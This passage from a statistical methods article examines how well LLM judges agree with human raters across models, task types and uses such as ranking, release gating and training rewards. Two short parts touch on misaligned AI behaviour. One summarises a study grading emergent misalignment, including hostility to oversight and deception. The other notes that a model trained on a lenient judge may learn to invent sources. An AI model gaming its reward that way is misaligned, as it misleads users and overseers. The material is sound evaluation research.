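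These figures are rough because the closest 20% of pairs in SummEval are only 24 pairs, and a tau of 0.42 means about 17 of them were in the right order. The human ranking is also least certain for close systems. When Deutsch and colleagues drew two samples of 100 articles and ranked the systems by human ratings on each, the tau between the two rankings was at most about 0.85, so some of the low agreement on close pairs must come from noise in the human ratings.

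Noise in the automatic scores is easier to remove. Researchers usually compute both the human and the automatic system averages from the 100 or so articles that people have rated, even though the automatic method can score all 11,490 articles in the test set. Scoring all of them automatically made the confidence intervals for tau 51% narrower on average in SummEval and 16% narrower in the other dataset. An evaluator can likewise run an AI judge on every prompt, including those without human ratings, since only the human averages have to come from the smaller sample. The prompts with human ratings should then be similar to those in the full set.

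Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, make the same point about search engines, where evaluations often include dozens of systems of very different quality. Adding more varied systems can raise the correlation even if the judge can't separate the best ones. Their experiment shows that adding systems can also lower it. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the relevance of documents in six artificial rankings of search results, built from human relevance labels with controlled mistakes. Tau between the judge's order of the six and the human order was 0.60 on one year's data and 0.87 on the next. When they added eight real search systems, seven of them based on language models, tau fell to 0.08 and 0.14.

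This happened because the judge ranked the language model systems above the artificial rankings, while the human labels mostly put them below. The scores below are from the first year and measure how high each system ranks relevant documents.

| System | Scored with human labels | Scored by Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, a keyword search | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| Best language model system | 0.747 | 0.947 |
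| Ideal order according to the human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |

Balog and colleagues call this clear evidence that judges are biased towards systems based on language models. That seems too strong. The ideal order was constructed from the same human labels that then scored it, so it benefits from every mistake and borderline decision in those labels. A second person with slightly different opinions would also have scored it lower. The comparison with BM25 has no such problem, and it shows no favouritism. The best language model system leads BM25 by 0.241 with human labels and by 0.235 with the judge's. In the second year, the leads of the same system are 0.216 and 0.214. (The judge is more lenient and its scores bunch nearer the top, so equal gaps don't completely rule out a bias.)

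To learn whether a judge can rank a new group of models, an evaluator should therefore validate the judge on models that are about as close together as the new ones, and report tau separately for close and distant pairs.

### Agreement on one model's outputs

Favouritism is most directly visible when the evaluator computes the judge's offset separately for each model. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) did this for the GPT and Claude families in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. In their study, 162 people worked with a GPT or Claude model on three tasks, such as writing a job application message, and GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5. Three human raters scored a sample of 54 submissions per task without knowing which model had helped produce them.

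| Family | Judge's mean score | Human mean score | Offset | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3.85 | 3.52 | +0.33 | 0.179 |
| Claude | 3.56 | 3.40 | +0.15 | 0.483 |

The judge scored both families higher than the human raters did, and the offset was 0.18 larger for its own family. This difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.02 to 0.38, so the data are compatible with both no favouritism and considerable favouritism.

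Morabito and colleagues argue that such an offset would not affect their results. This is true for their main question, whether showing people a flattering or unflattering description of a model beforehand changes how they rate it and work with it. Each kind of description appeared equally often in both families, so favouritism towards one family would cancel out. But the offset would affect a comparison between the families. Across all 162 participants, GPT-5 scored work done with GPT models 0.15 points higher than work done with Claude models (p = 0.006). If the true difference in offsets is 0.18, favouritism accounts for the whole gap.

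The two correlations, 0.179 and 0.483, are weaker evidence than they look. Their p-values imply about 27 participants in each family, and in samples of that size the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.2.

Detecting favouritism takes more data than detecting an offset that applies to every model, because the evaluator has to compare two offsets, each with its own error. In the running example, with 160 verdict pairs per model, 15% disagreement and the design effect of 2.4 from earlier, the difference between two models' offsets has a margin of about ±13 percentage points. Most models worth comparing differ by less than that. The margin shrinks somewhat if the same prompts are hard to judge for both models.

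Agreement, like the offset, can vary between models. *Autorubric* reports agreement for three AI research assistants that answered 65 questions, with 931 one-off criteria in total. This agreement is between two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, not between a judge and human raters.

| Research assistant | Percent agreement | Kappa | Gemini 3 Flash's score minus Sonnet 4.5's |
|---|---|---|---|
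| Grok3 DeepSearch | 82.9% | 0.654 | +0.039 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 77.2% | 0.497 | +0.151 |
| Gemini DeepResearch | 75.4% | 0.398 | +0.118 |
| All three | 78.5% | 0.532 | |

With 931 verdict pairs for each assistant, the difference between Grok3's kappa of 0.654 and Gemini DeepResearch's 0.398 is too large to be chance, even after a generous allowance for clustering. Roughly 0.10 of the 0.26 gap is due to the base rate. Gemini DeepResearch met the most criteria, which raises expected agreement and lowers kappa. If its expected agreement had been the same as Grok3's, its kappa would have been about 0.50. The rest of the gap reflects more frequent disagreement about its answers. The paper suggests that both judges easily notice what the weakest assistant has left out, while the strongest one's answers are harder to assess. If that is generally true, agreement measured on last year's models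 will overstate agreement on this year's stronger ones.

Both judges ranked the three assistants in the same order overall. This is weak evidence of agreement, since two random orders of three models match one time in six. On individual questions, the judges gave the same order only 15 times out of 65 (23%), hardly more than the 17% expected by chance. They agreed much more on which questions were hard. Their scores for the same assistant across the 65 questions had correlations of 0.54 to 0.82, and this kind of agreement inflates a global correlation.

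The order of the top two systems also depends on the judge. Sonnet 4.5 scored Gemini DeepResearch 0.073 above OpenAI's assistant (p = 0.003), and Gemini 3 Flash scored it 0.039 above (p = 0.22). An older Claude model, the judge originally used with these questions, scored OpenAI's assistant 0.010 above Gemini DeepResearch.

### Whether to pool the models

*FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about sensor data from industrial robots, argues for ignoring these differences on the grounds that agreement is "a property of the judges". It therefore computes agreement over all six evaluated models together. Three judges scored each of the 6,617 answers 0, 0.5 or 1, and the median was the final score. The judges were unanimous on 87.5% of answers, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.60.

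Pooling gives the most precise estimate of how noisy the panel is on a mixture of answers like this one. But agreement also depends on the answers. The two judges in *Autorubric* were the same for all three assistants, and their kappa still ranged from 0.40 to 0.65. Pooling across models also has the same problem as flattening across criteria, since agreement rises when judges simply favor the models that are generally better.

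The more serious objection is that the three judges in *FactoryBench* (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2) are also three of the six evaluated models, and pooled agreement can hardly reveal whether a judge favours its own answers. Suppose GPT-5.1 wrongly raised 3% of its own answers from 0 to 1. Its own answers are about a sixth of the total, so its agreement with the other judges would fall by only half a percentage point. But the score it gave itself would rise by three points, which is more than its 1.6-point lead on the benchmark's free-form questions (21.5% to 19.9%).

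Taking the median is a good defence against favouritism, because one judge's bias has no effect on an answer's score if the other two agree. It fails if two judges share a bias, as Haiku and Flash-Lite did in Han and Kim's study when both underrated Anthropic's models. The benchmark has no human raters, so it can't show whether that happened. Its existing verdicts could at least show whether any judge scores its own answers differently than the other two do. With about 1,100 answers per model and judges that seldom differ by more than half a point, each of these differences would have a margin of error of about one percentage point.

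## Agreement per task type

A task type is a group of prompts for the same kind of work. It can be a subject such as tax law, a benchmark such as SummEval, a language, or a kind of behaviour such as flattery. Many evaluators compute agreement at this level because the groups are fairly large and still correspond to decisions people have to make. In the 480-pair example, each of the two task types has 240 verdict pairs, equivalent to about 100 independent pairs after allowing for clustering, so a kappa of 0.70 has a margin of ±0.14.

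An average over all tasks can hide sizable errors on individual tasks. *Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026) compared a ChatGPT judge with two instructors on 930 written answers from three university courses. Over all the answers, the judge scored only 0.10 points out of 15 below the instructors' average, because larger differences in the individual courses nearly cancelled out. The judge scored 0.44 points above the instructors' average in a course on prompt engineering, 0.50 below it in one on Photoshop and 0.59 below it in one on AI video. Each of these differences is larger than its margin of error, which is roughly ±0.2 for the two big courses and ±0.4 for the small one.

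### Intraclass correlation across six benchmarks

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied how the grading scale affects agreement. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. For each item, the researchers averaged the students' scores and the models' scores, then compared the two averages using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). This is the same idea as the ρ used earlier for clustering, with each item as a cluster of scores:

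ICC = (MS_I − MS_E) / (MS_I + (k − 1)MS_E + (k/n)(MS_R − MS_E))

Here n is the number of items and k is the number of raters (two, the student average and the model average). MS_I is k times the variance of the items' average scores, MS_R is n times the variance of the raters' average scores, and MS_E measures the variation not explained by differences between items or between raters. The earlier judge gave 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to responses that humans gave 5, 4, 3 and 2. For these scores, MS_I is 3.33, MS_R is 2 and MS_E is 0, so the ICC is 3.33 / (3.33 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.77, while Pearson's correlation is 1.

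On the 0–5 scale, the results were:

| Benchmark | What the raters scored | ICC | Average error, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 10.2% |
| MoralChoice | A decision in a moral dilemma | 0.891 | 9.5% |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity of a text | 0.862 | 13.0% |
| SummEval | A news summary | 0.582 | 10.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of an answer | 0.565 | 15.7% |
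| MT-Bench | A chatbot's answer | 0.517 | 8.5% |
| All 150 items | | 0.853 | 11.1% |

Li and colleagues warn that pooled reliability can mask differences between benchmarks. Here the pooled ICC is well above 0.72, the average of the six benchmark ICCs. With 25 items per benchmark, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.80 to 0.96 for STS-B and from 0.17 to 0.75 for MT-Bench, so the difference between those two is probably real. The order of the three lowest benchmarks could easily be due to chance.

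A low ICC doesn't always mean that the judges' scores are far from the human ones. MT-Bench has the lowest ICC in the table but also the smallest average error, likely because its 25 answers were of similar quality. Calculated from the ICC and the average error, the standard deviation of the items' underlying scores is about 0.4 points on MT-Bench and 1.4 on STS-B. If the MT-Bench answers had varied as much as the STS-B sentence pairs, errors of the same size would have given an ICC of about 0.93. Li and colleagues attribute the three low figures to questions that are hard to score without more context. This explanation fits TruthfulQA, which had the largest errors, better than it fits MT-Bench.

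Pooling has the opposite effect because it mixes items that deserve very different scores, which widens the spread and raises the ICC. Flattening raises kappa in a similar way when criteria have different base rates. Deliberately picking items from across the score range has the same effect as pooling. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which chose its human-rated sample this way, warns that its agreement figures apply only to that sample.

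The masking is even stronger for agreement among the judges themselves. The reliability of the six models' average score was 0.944 over all items but only 0.573 on SummEval, where the students reached 0.930. The students rated the same summaries, so a narrow spread of quality can't explain the models' low reliability. Averaging twelve students rather than six raises reliability, but six would still have reached about 0.87.

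The best scale also depended on the benchmark. The 0–5 scale had the highest pooled ICC, at 0.853, compared with 0.840 for 0–100 and 0.805 for 0–10. It came first on four of the six benchmarks, but the 0–100 scale did best on STS-B and the 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench. Those two benchmarks had only 25 items each, so these results are weak evidence for choosing a different scale per task.

### How much agreement varies between tasks

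The best-known earlier evidence is JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human annotations. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) had 11 language models repeat the annotations. Among the datasets with categorical labels, GPT-4o's kappa ranged from 0.84 for choosing the response that follows an instruction better to −0.24 for judging the safety of conversations in DICES-990.

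Part of this variation comes from how hard the tasks are for people. On DICES-990, the kappa between a single annotator and the combined human label was only 0.27. But difficulty doesn't explain all of the variation, because on Topical-Chat the single annotator's kappa was 0.58 and GPT-4o's was 0.05. Bavaresco and colleagues also replaced refusals and other invalid answers with random ones, which pulls kappa towards 0. However, all six of the models with the most valid answers had negative kappas on DICES-990, which seems more likely to come from a shared misunderstanding of the safety question.

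Newer judges score higher on many tasks, but their agreement still varies by task. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including several released in 2026, on three benchmarks of paired responses. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. On JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, and on RewardBench it ranged from 0.62 to 0.90. Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B were almost level on MT-Bench (0.489 and 0.465) but far apart on JudgeBench (0.875 and 0.283). A developer who compared them only on MT-Bench would have missed that gap.

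The low figures on MT-Bench partly reflect ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of the human preferences, which would give a kappa of about 0.70 with two balanced verdicts, but its kappa was 0.511. The likely reason is that Norman and colleagues leave the comparisons that humans called a tie out of percent agreement but apparently include them in kappa. They instead attribute the low kappa to the benchmark's balanced labels, which they say raise chance agreement, but balance lowers it.

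Task types that are hard for one judge may be easy for another. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, compared two small judges with nine human raters on 60 responses in each of five categories. On mathematics, the correlation with human scores was 0.03 for Llama 3 8B and 0.51 for Qwen2.5 7B. On following instructions, it was 0.46 for Llama and 0.15 for Qwen. Both judges are weak by current standards and the responses came from GPT-2, so the values themselves are a poor guide to how newer judges would perform.

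Each task type, like each criterion, needs its own measure of agreement between humans for comparison. In the university courses, the judge's ICC with the instructors' average was lowest for AI video, at 0.685, but the two instructors' ICC with each other was only 0.679. The judge fell furthest behind in Photoshop, where it reached 0.770 and the instructors 0.883. Kim and colleagues used a version of the ICC that ignores a constant offset between raters. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many language communities, reports judge–human kappas from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. Agreement between humans ranged from 0.59 for Ukrainian to 1.00 for Luganda.

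The differences aren't always large. In *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark of educational tasks, the chosen judge had an average weighted kappa of 0.83 with human labels over three task families, and kappa between human raters was between 0.82 and 0.88. But the benchmark's sample was balanced across the score range, which tends to raise kappa in every family.

### Mixed criteria and movable boundaries

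The main drawback of grouping by task is that each group mixes criteria. Li and colleagues asked for a single MT-Bench score that covered helpfulness, correctness, depth and clarity, so an ICC of 0.517 can't show which of the four caused the disagreement. In JUDGE-BENCH, GPT-4o's kappa of 0.49 on ToxicChat averages two properties. The reported standard deviation implies a kappa of about 0.74 on one and 0.24 on the other.

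In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges and three people scored the same answers to questions about culture on three rubrics, and agreement varied by rubric. The average judge–human correlation was 0.418 for task quality, which is 88% of the correlation between people. On the two more subjective rubrics it was 0.207 and 0.239, or 58% and 66% of the human figures. A single average for "cultural questions" would hide these differences. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* reports the same pattern in agreement between judges. Within the category of violence, judges agreed fairly well on whether a response was a refusal but poorly on whether it was culturally sensitive.

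The other drawback is that the analyst decides where one task type ends and the next begins. Bavaresco and colleagues regrouped their datasets in several ways. They found that judges agreed more with non-experts than with experts, and more on human-written text than on machine-generated text. They take the second result as a sign that judges are biased towards machine-generated text. But the datasets of human-written and machine-generated text also contain different tasks, which could also explain the result.

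*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both drawbacks. It measures emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts. The study sorted 3,202 prompts into eight kinds of misbehaviour and used two judges to decide whether each response was misaligned. The table gives each judge's kappa with human labels.

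| Behaviour | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility to human oversight | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Hallucination | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Sycophancy | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Dangerous content | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Discrimination | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Abusive content | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Deception | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Each behaviour has only about 22 labelled responses, so these groups, like those in *ProactBench*, are too small to rank. If a judge's true kappa were 0.60 on all eight behaviours, the lowest of the eight estimates would average about 0.36, so the 0.30 for weapons is hardly surprising. Its appearance for both judges adds little evidence, because they graded the same responses. Domingues and colleagues rightly use the macro-average as their main summary.

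The two judges agreed with each other much better than with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.80 averaged over the behaviours and 0.83 over all 4.96 million responses together. Their lowest kappas with each other were 0.61 for sycophancy and 0.69 for weapons. On abusive content, their kappa with each other was above 0.88, but their kappas with the human labels were 0.51 and 0.59. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the human-labelled sample deliberately includes many difficult cases.

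The weapons group also shows how agreement depends on the way prompts are grouped. Of its 400 prompts, 93 are adversarial requests for information about weapons. The other 307 are exam questions about biology and chemistry with the answer options removed. People could reasonably disagree about whether a correct answer to such a question is misaligned, which might explain the low kappa. Some other requests about chemical and biological harm are in the "dangerous content" group. Moving them, or separating the exam questions, could change the figures for both groups even if the judges stayed the same.

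### Reweighting to a different mix of tasks

An overall agreement figure describes the mix of tasks in the test set, which may differ from the mix the judge will face in use. Suppose a judge agrees with humans on 95% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones. On a test set in which 80% of the tasks are easy, it scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90%. On a workload in which 80% are hard, it scores 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 70 = 75%. In general,

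expected agreement on the workload = Σ q_g p_g

where q_g is the share of the workload that belongs to task type g, and p_g is percent agreement on that type in the test set.

Reweighting costs precision if the test set has few of the tasks that matter most. With 160 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, the 90% has a margin of about ±4 percentage points. The reweighted 75% has a margin of ±11, because it depends mostly on the 40 hard tasks. The effective sample size shows the loss:

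n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Each item's weight wᵢ is its type's share of the workload divided by its share of the test set, here 0.25 for an easy task and 4 for a hard one. With these weights, the 200 items give an agreement estimate about as precise as one from 62 equally weighted items.

Kappa can't be reweighted by averaging the kappas of the task types, because expected agreement depends on the base rate of the whole mix. Suppose the judge and the human each pass 90% of responses to easy tasks and 20% of responses to hard ones:

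| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Workload, 80% hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "met" | 87.5% | 5% | 21.5% |
| Only one "met" | 5% | 30% | 25% |
| Neither "met" | 7.5% | 65% | 53.5% |
| Percent agreement | 95% | 70% | 75% |
| Kappa | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.44 |

The correct procedure is to reweight the cells of the table and compute kappa from the result, which gives 0.44. Averaging the two kappas with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 gives only 0.19. The 0.44 is still a flattened kappa, though. Pooled kappa, computed from the reweighted observed and expected agreement, is 0.14.

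Domingues and colleagues reweighted their human-labelled sample to match the full set of responses, because they had grouped the responses by how hard they seemed to judge and sampled the harder groups much more heavily. Each labelled response represents 922 responses in the group that two earlier judges both called clearly aligned, and 43 in the group with unreadable scores. Reweighting lowered kappa from 0.740 to 0.585 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.624 to 0.525 for GPT-4.1 mini.

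This is surprising, since giving difficult cases less weight should normally raise agreement. It may be due to chance, because the effective sample size was about 35 out of roughly 185 and the intervals became two to three times as wide. Domingues and colleagues therefore chose their judges by the unweighted figures. This is sensible for comparing judges, but 0.740 shouldn't be read as the agreement to expect across the benchmark.

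Reweighting also assumes that the judge does equally well on a given type of task in the test set and in the workload. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, set out the conditions for a related problem, correcting a judge's stated confidence when it moves to a new task. The relation between an item and its correct label has to be the same in both tasks, and the original data have to cover every kind of item in the new one. Reweighting likewise can't make up for a task type that is missing from the test set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes a similar assumption, that a judge's error rates on good and on bad responses stay fixed when the share of good responses changes. This is more plausible within one task type than across several, because the easy and hard tasks above have very different error rates.

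A few labels from the new task may help more than an elaborate correction. In Afrin and Shihab's experiments on eight kinds of task, corrections fitted to another task had a harm rate of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for a simpler correction fitted to 16 labelled items from the new task. Estimating agreement takes more than 16 labels. In the example with 40 hard tasks, having humans grade another 100 from the actual workload would cut the margin of error from ±11 points to about ±6. It would also show whether the hard tasks in use are harder than those in the test set.

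## Matching the level to the use of the judge

The level to report depends on which of the judge's errors would lead to a bad decision. For five common uses, the errors and levels are as follows:

| Use of the judge | Error that does the harm | Aggregation level | Figure that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | More leniency towards some models than others | One model | Difference in error rates or offset between models |
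| Estimating one model's pass rate | Wrong passes and wrong fails that don't cancel | One model | Shares of good and of bad responses the judge passes |
| Blocking a release | Missed failures | One criterion | Share of failures the judge catches |
| Rewarding a model in training | Wrong passes the model can learn to produce | One criterion, within a prompt | Share of the judge's passes that humans confirm |
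| Repairing a rubric or judge prompt | Consistent misreading of a requirement | One criterion | Kappa, the direction of disagreements, and human agreement |

None of these uses calls for one agreement figure over all the data.

### Ranking models

Suppose a judge passes a share s of good responses and a share f of bad ones. A model whose true pass rate is x then gets a measured pass rate of sx + f(1 − x). *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that if s and f are the same for every model, the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by s − f, known as Youden's J. In the first example of 60 responses, the judge passed 34 of the 40 good responses and 2 of the 20 bad ones, so J is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75. A true lead of ten points would be measured as 7.5 points. The models would still be ranked correctly, and using more prompts can make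 up for the smaller gap.

The order of the models can change when the judge's error rates differ between them. If two models each have a true pass rate of 60%, but the judge passes 10% of A's bad responses and 30% of B's, B scores eight points higher.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower (95% interval −17.3 to −7.9). J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting both scores with a single set of error rates put Gemma even further behind, by 33 points.

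On mathematics questions, J did not differ significantly between the two models. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind (−15.6 to −3.0), although the models were practically level. A non-significant difference in J does not justify sharing error rates between models on its own, so the evaluator needs human verdicts on each model's outputs.

### Correcting a comparison with a small human sample

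Prediction-powered evaluation uses a small human sample to correct a large number of judge scores. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply it to comparisons between translation systems. For two models A and B, it works as follows:

1. Humans and the judge score both models' answers to L randomly chosen prompts.
2. The judge alone scores both models' answers to U further prompts.
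3. For each prompt, the evaluator subtracts B's score from A's. Call the difference d for the human scores and f for the judge's.
4. The estimate of A's lead is d̄_L + λ(f̄_U − f̄_L), where each bar marks an average over the L or the U prompts.

Suppose humans put A ahead by 0.03 on 80 prompts, while the judge puts A ahead by 0.12 on the same prompts and by 0.10 on 800 others. Any constant bias towards A is in both of the judge's averages, so it cancels when they are subtracted. The remaining difference suggests that A does slightly better on the 80 prompts than usual. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.03 + 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.12) = 0.02.

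The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, so the evaluator can choose the λ that gives the smallest variance. If U is much larger than L, f̄_U has almost no sampling error, and the variance is approximately

Var(d − λf) / L = (Var(d) − 2λ Cov(d, f) + λ² Var(f)) / L

This is smallest at λ = Cov(d, f) / Var(f), where it equals

Var(d)(1 − r²) / L

with r the correlation between d and f across prompts. Human scores alone would give Var(d)/L, so they would need L/(1 − r²) prompts to be as precise. The share of human scoring saved is therefore r². Averaging r² over all pairs of models gives the prediction-powered saving ratio.

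A ratio of 0.4 means that, on average, 120 human-scored prompts with the judge give the same precision as 200 without it. The saving is smaller when judge scores are limited. With L human-scored prompts, U others and a correlation of r, the exact factor is r²U/(L + U), so 0.4 becomes 0.32 with 200 human-scored prompts and 800 others. A ratio of 0.4 also requires a correlation of about 0.63, which is high for differences between answers to the same prompt. In the six translation datasets that Gao and colleagues used, the correlation averaged between 0.17 and 0.25 over all scoring methods and pairs of systems, and a correlation of 0.25 reduces the number of human-scored prompts needed by only 6%.

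The saving ratio doesn't measure agreement, because it squares the correlation and so loses the sign. A judge that consistently preferred the worse answer, with a correlation of −0.63, would save just as much human work. Constant favouritism doesn't affect the ratio either. A high ratio therefore supports using the judge alongside human scores, but not alone. When GEMBA, the GPT-based translation judge, compared systems without human scores, its 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With the correction, coverage was close to 95% and the intervals were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

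The method needs more than a few human scores. In simulations with 20 human-scored prompts and no true difference, the standard test gave false positives up to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the signs of d and f together, kept the rate close to 5%.

In Fiedler's biology comparison, a prediction-powered estimate with separate human labels for each model put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Using a second judge gave almost the same overestimate, so the labelled questions probably happened to favour Gemma.

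### Estimating one model's pass rate

An offset that applies equally to every model doesn't change their ranking, but it does make their pass rates wrong. If a judge passes 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones, a model with a true pass rate of 10% would score 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 36%. The judge's two kinds of error cancel only when the true rate is 75%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* reverses this calculation:

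true pass rate = (measured pass rate − f) / (s − f)

Here the corrected rate is (0.36 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.10. The evaluator has to estimate s and f from human verdicts, and dividing by J magnifies any error in them. If humans grade 100 good and 100 bad responses, the corrected rate has a margin of about ±13.5 points, even if the judge grades unlimited responses. Because 90% of this model's responses are bad, the error rate on bad responses matters more, and splitting the same 200 human grades into 14 good and 186 bad responses reduces the margin to about ±10 points. The paper recommends grading a pilot sample of about ten of each kind and using it to decide how to split the rest.

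But in this example, the evaluator would get a much smaller margin, about ±4.2 points, by simply ignoring the judge and having humans grade 200 randomly chosen responses from the model. A prediction-powered estimate from the same 200 responses would reduce the margin to about ±3.9. The correction based on error rates is more useful for a judge with a high J, or when the human verdicts come from a sample with a different pass rate.

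### Blocking a release on one criterion

If a developer will withhold a model that breaks a safety rule too often, the judge has to notice violations. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 contain a violation. The kappas are calculated from their counts:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 |
| Good responses wrongly flagged | 133 of 917 | 69 of 917 |
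| Percent agreement | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Percent agreement and kappa are both higher for Judge B, even though it misses 36 violations and Judge A misses 20. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing by J, or by balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2 and so gives the same order. That works here, but J gives equal weight to a one-point rise in the miss rate and a one-point rise in the false alarm rate. In a release decision, people can review false alarms but will not review the violations the judge missed, so it makes more sense to set the share of violations the judge must catch, then pick the judge with the fewest false alarms among those that reach it.

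It takes many violations to show that a judge rarely misses one. Ruling out a miss rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence requires the judge to catch 59 out of 59 violations. If 5% of responses contain a violation, finding 59 takes about 1,180 randomly chosen responses.

The human verdicts can also be a poor target, because a rater may have to choose one verdict for a comment that is toxic on one reading and harmless on another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this forced choice from a response set, which contains every verdict the rater finds reasonable. A judge and a human can have the same response set and still disagree when forced to choose. They can also both choose "not toxic" when only the human finds "toxic" reasonable too. That difference matters to a developer who wants to block anything arguably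 toxic.

Guerdan and colleagues compared eight judges on 11 rating tasks. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most with forced-choice human ratings, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. But when the task was to decide which outputs to block, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small's.

Guerdan and colleagues had only forced choices from people, so they modelled the human response sets in this comparison by varying the assumed chance that someone who chose the negative verdict would also have accepted the positive one. The 30% therefore shows how badly forced-choice agreement can mislead, but not how often it does. Their main remedy takes little effort. The rubric should tell raters what to do when both verdicts seem reasonable, or offer a clearly defined "maybe". If forced-choice ratings already exist, collecting both forced-choice and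 response-set ratings on about 100 items worked almost as well in their experiments as knowing how raters resolve their doubts.

### Rewarding a model in training

Training a model on a judge's verdicts makes the model produce more of whatever the judge passes. Random errors in the verdicts partly average out, but consistent wrong passes don't. If a judge passes any answer that cites a source, the model may learn to invent sources. Agreement measured before training could miss this problem because few responses would contain invented sources yet. The evaluator should therefore have humans check samples from the model during training, especially responses that the judge passed.

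Many training methods compare several responses to the same prompt, so a judge gets no useful credit for knowing which prompts are hard. Agreement within a prompt is the relevant figure, and wrong passes matter most on prompts where good responses are rare. Suppose only 10% of responses to a prompt are good:

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good responses passed | 90% | 60% |
| Bad responses passed | 10% | 1% |
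| Youden's J | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Share of passes that are correct | 50% | 87% |

J is higher for the lenient judge, but half of the responses that judge rewards are bad. The strict judge is probably the safer source of rewards, unless the good responses it rejects are all of one kind that the model ought to learn. This recommendation comes from reasoning about how training works, not from an experiment comparing trained models.

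### Repairing a rubric or a judge prompt

A developer revising a judge's criteria needs a separate agreement figure for each criterion, because each can be rewritten on its own. A low kappa points to a criterion worth examining and, if the human raters agree with each other, the direction of the judge's errors suggests what to change. If the judge wrongly fails 15 responses and wrongly passes none, it is probably applying a stricter standard than the human raters.

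Examples can show a judge a scoring standard that the written instructions leave out. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) added four human-scored examples to the prompts of four GPT and Gemini models. This raised every model's correlation with the human ratings on SummEval, by 0.06 to 0.15. They attribute the gain partly to the models using the scale more like the human raters did. Asking the models to reason step by step was less reliable, and lowered performance in 45% of cases across five datasets. These are 2024 models, so newer judges may respond differently.

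### Whether a judge may replace a human rater

Calderon and colleagues designed their test for a different question, namely whether a judge can take the place of a human annotator. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, check whether the judge or that annotator agrees better with the remaining ones.
2. Compute the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge.
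3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly greater than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of the judge.
4. Repeat for every annotator, and correct for the number of tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The test requires at least three annotators, with at least 30 items each and preferably 50 to 100. The user must also choose ε, and Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. This choice largely determines the result. Almost every model they tested passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost none did when it was below 0.05. A judge can also pass without being as good as the annotators. When ε is 0.2, for example, a judge that does at least as well as an expert on 75% of items can pass even if the expert does at least as well as the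 judge on 90%.

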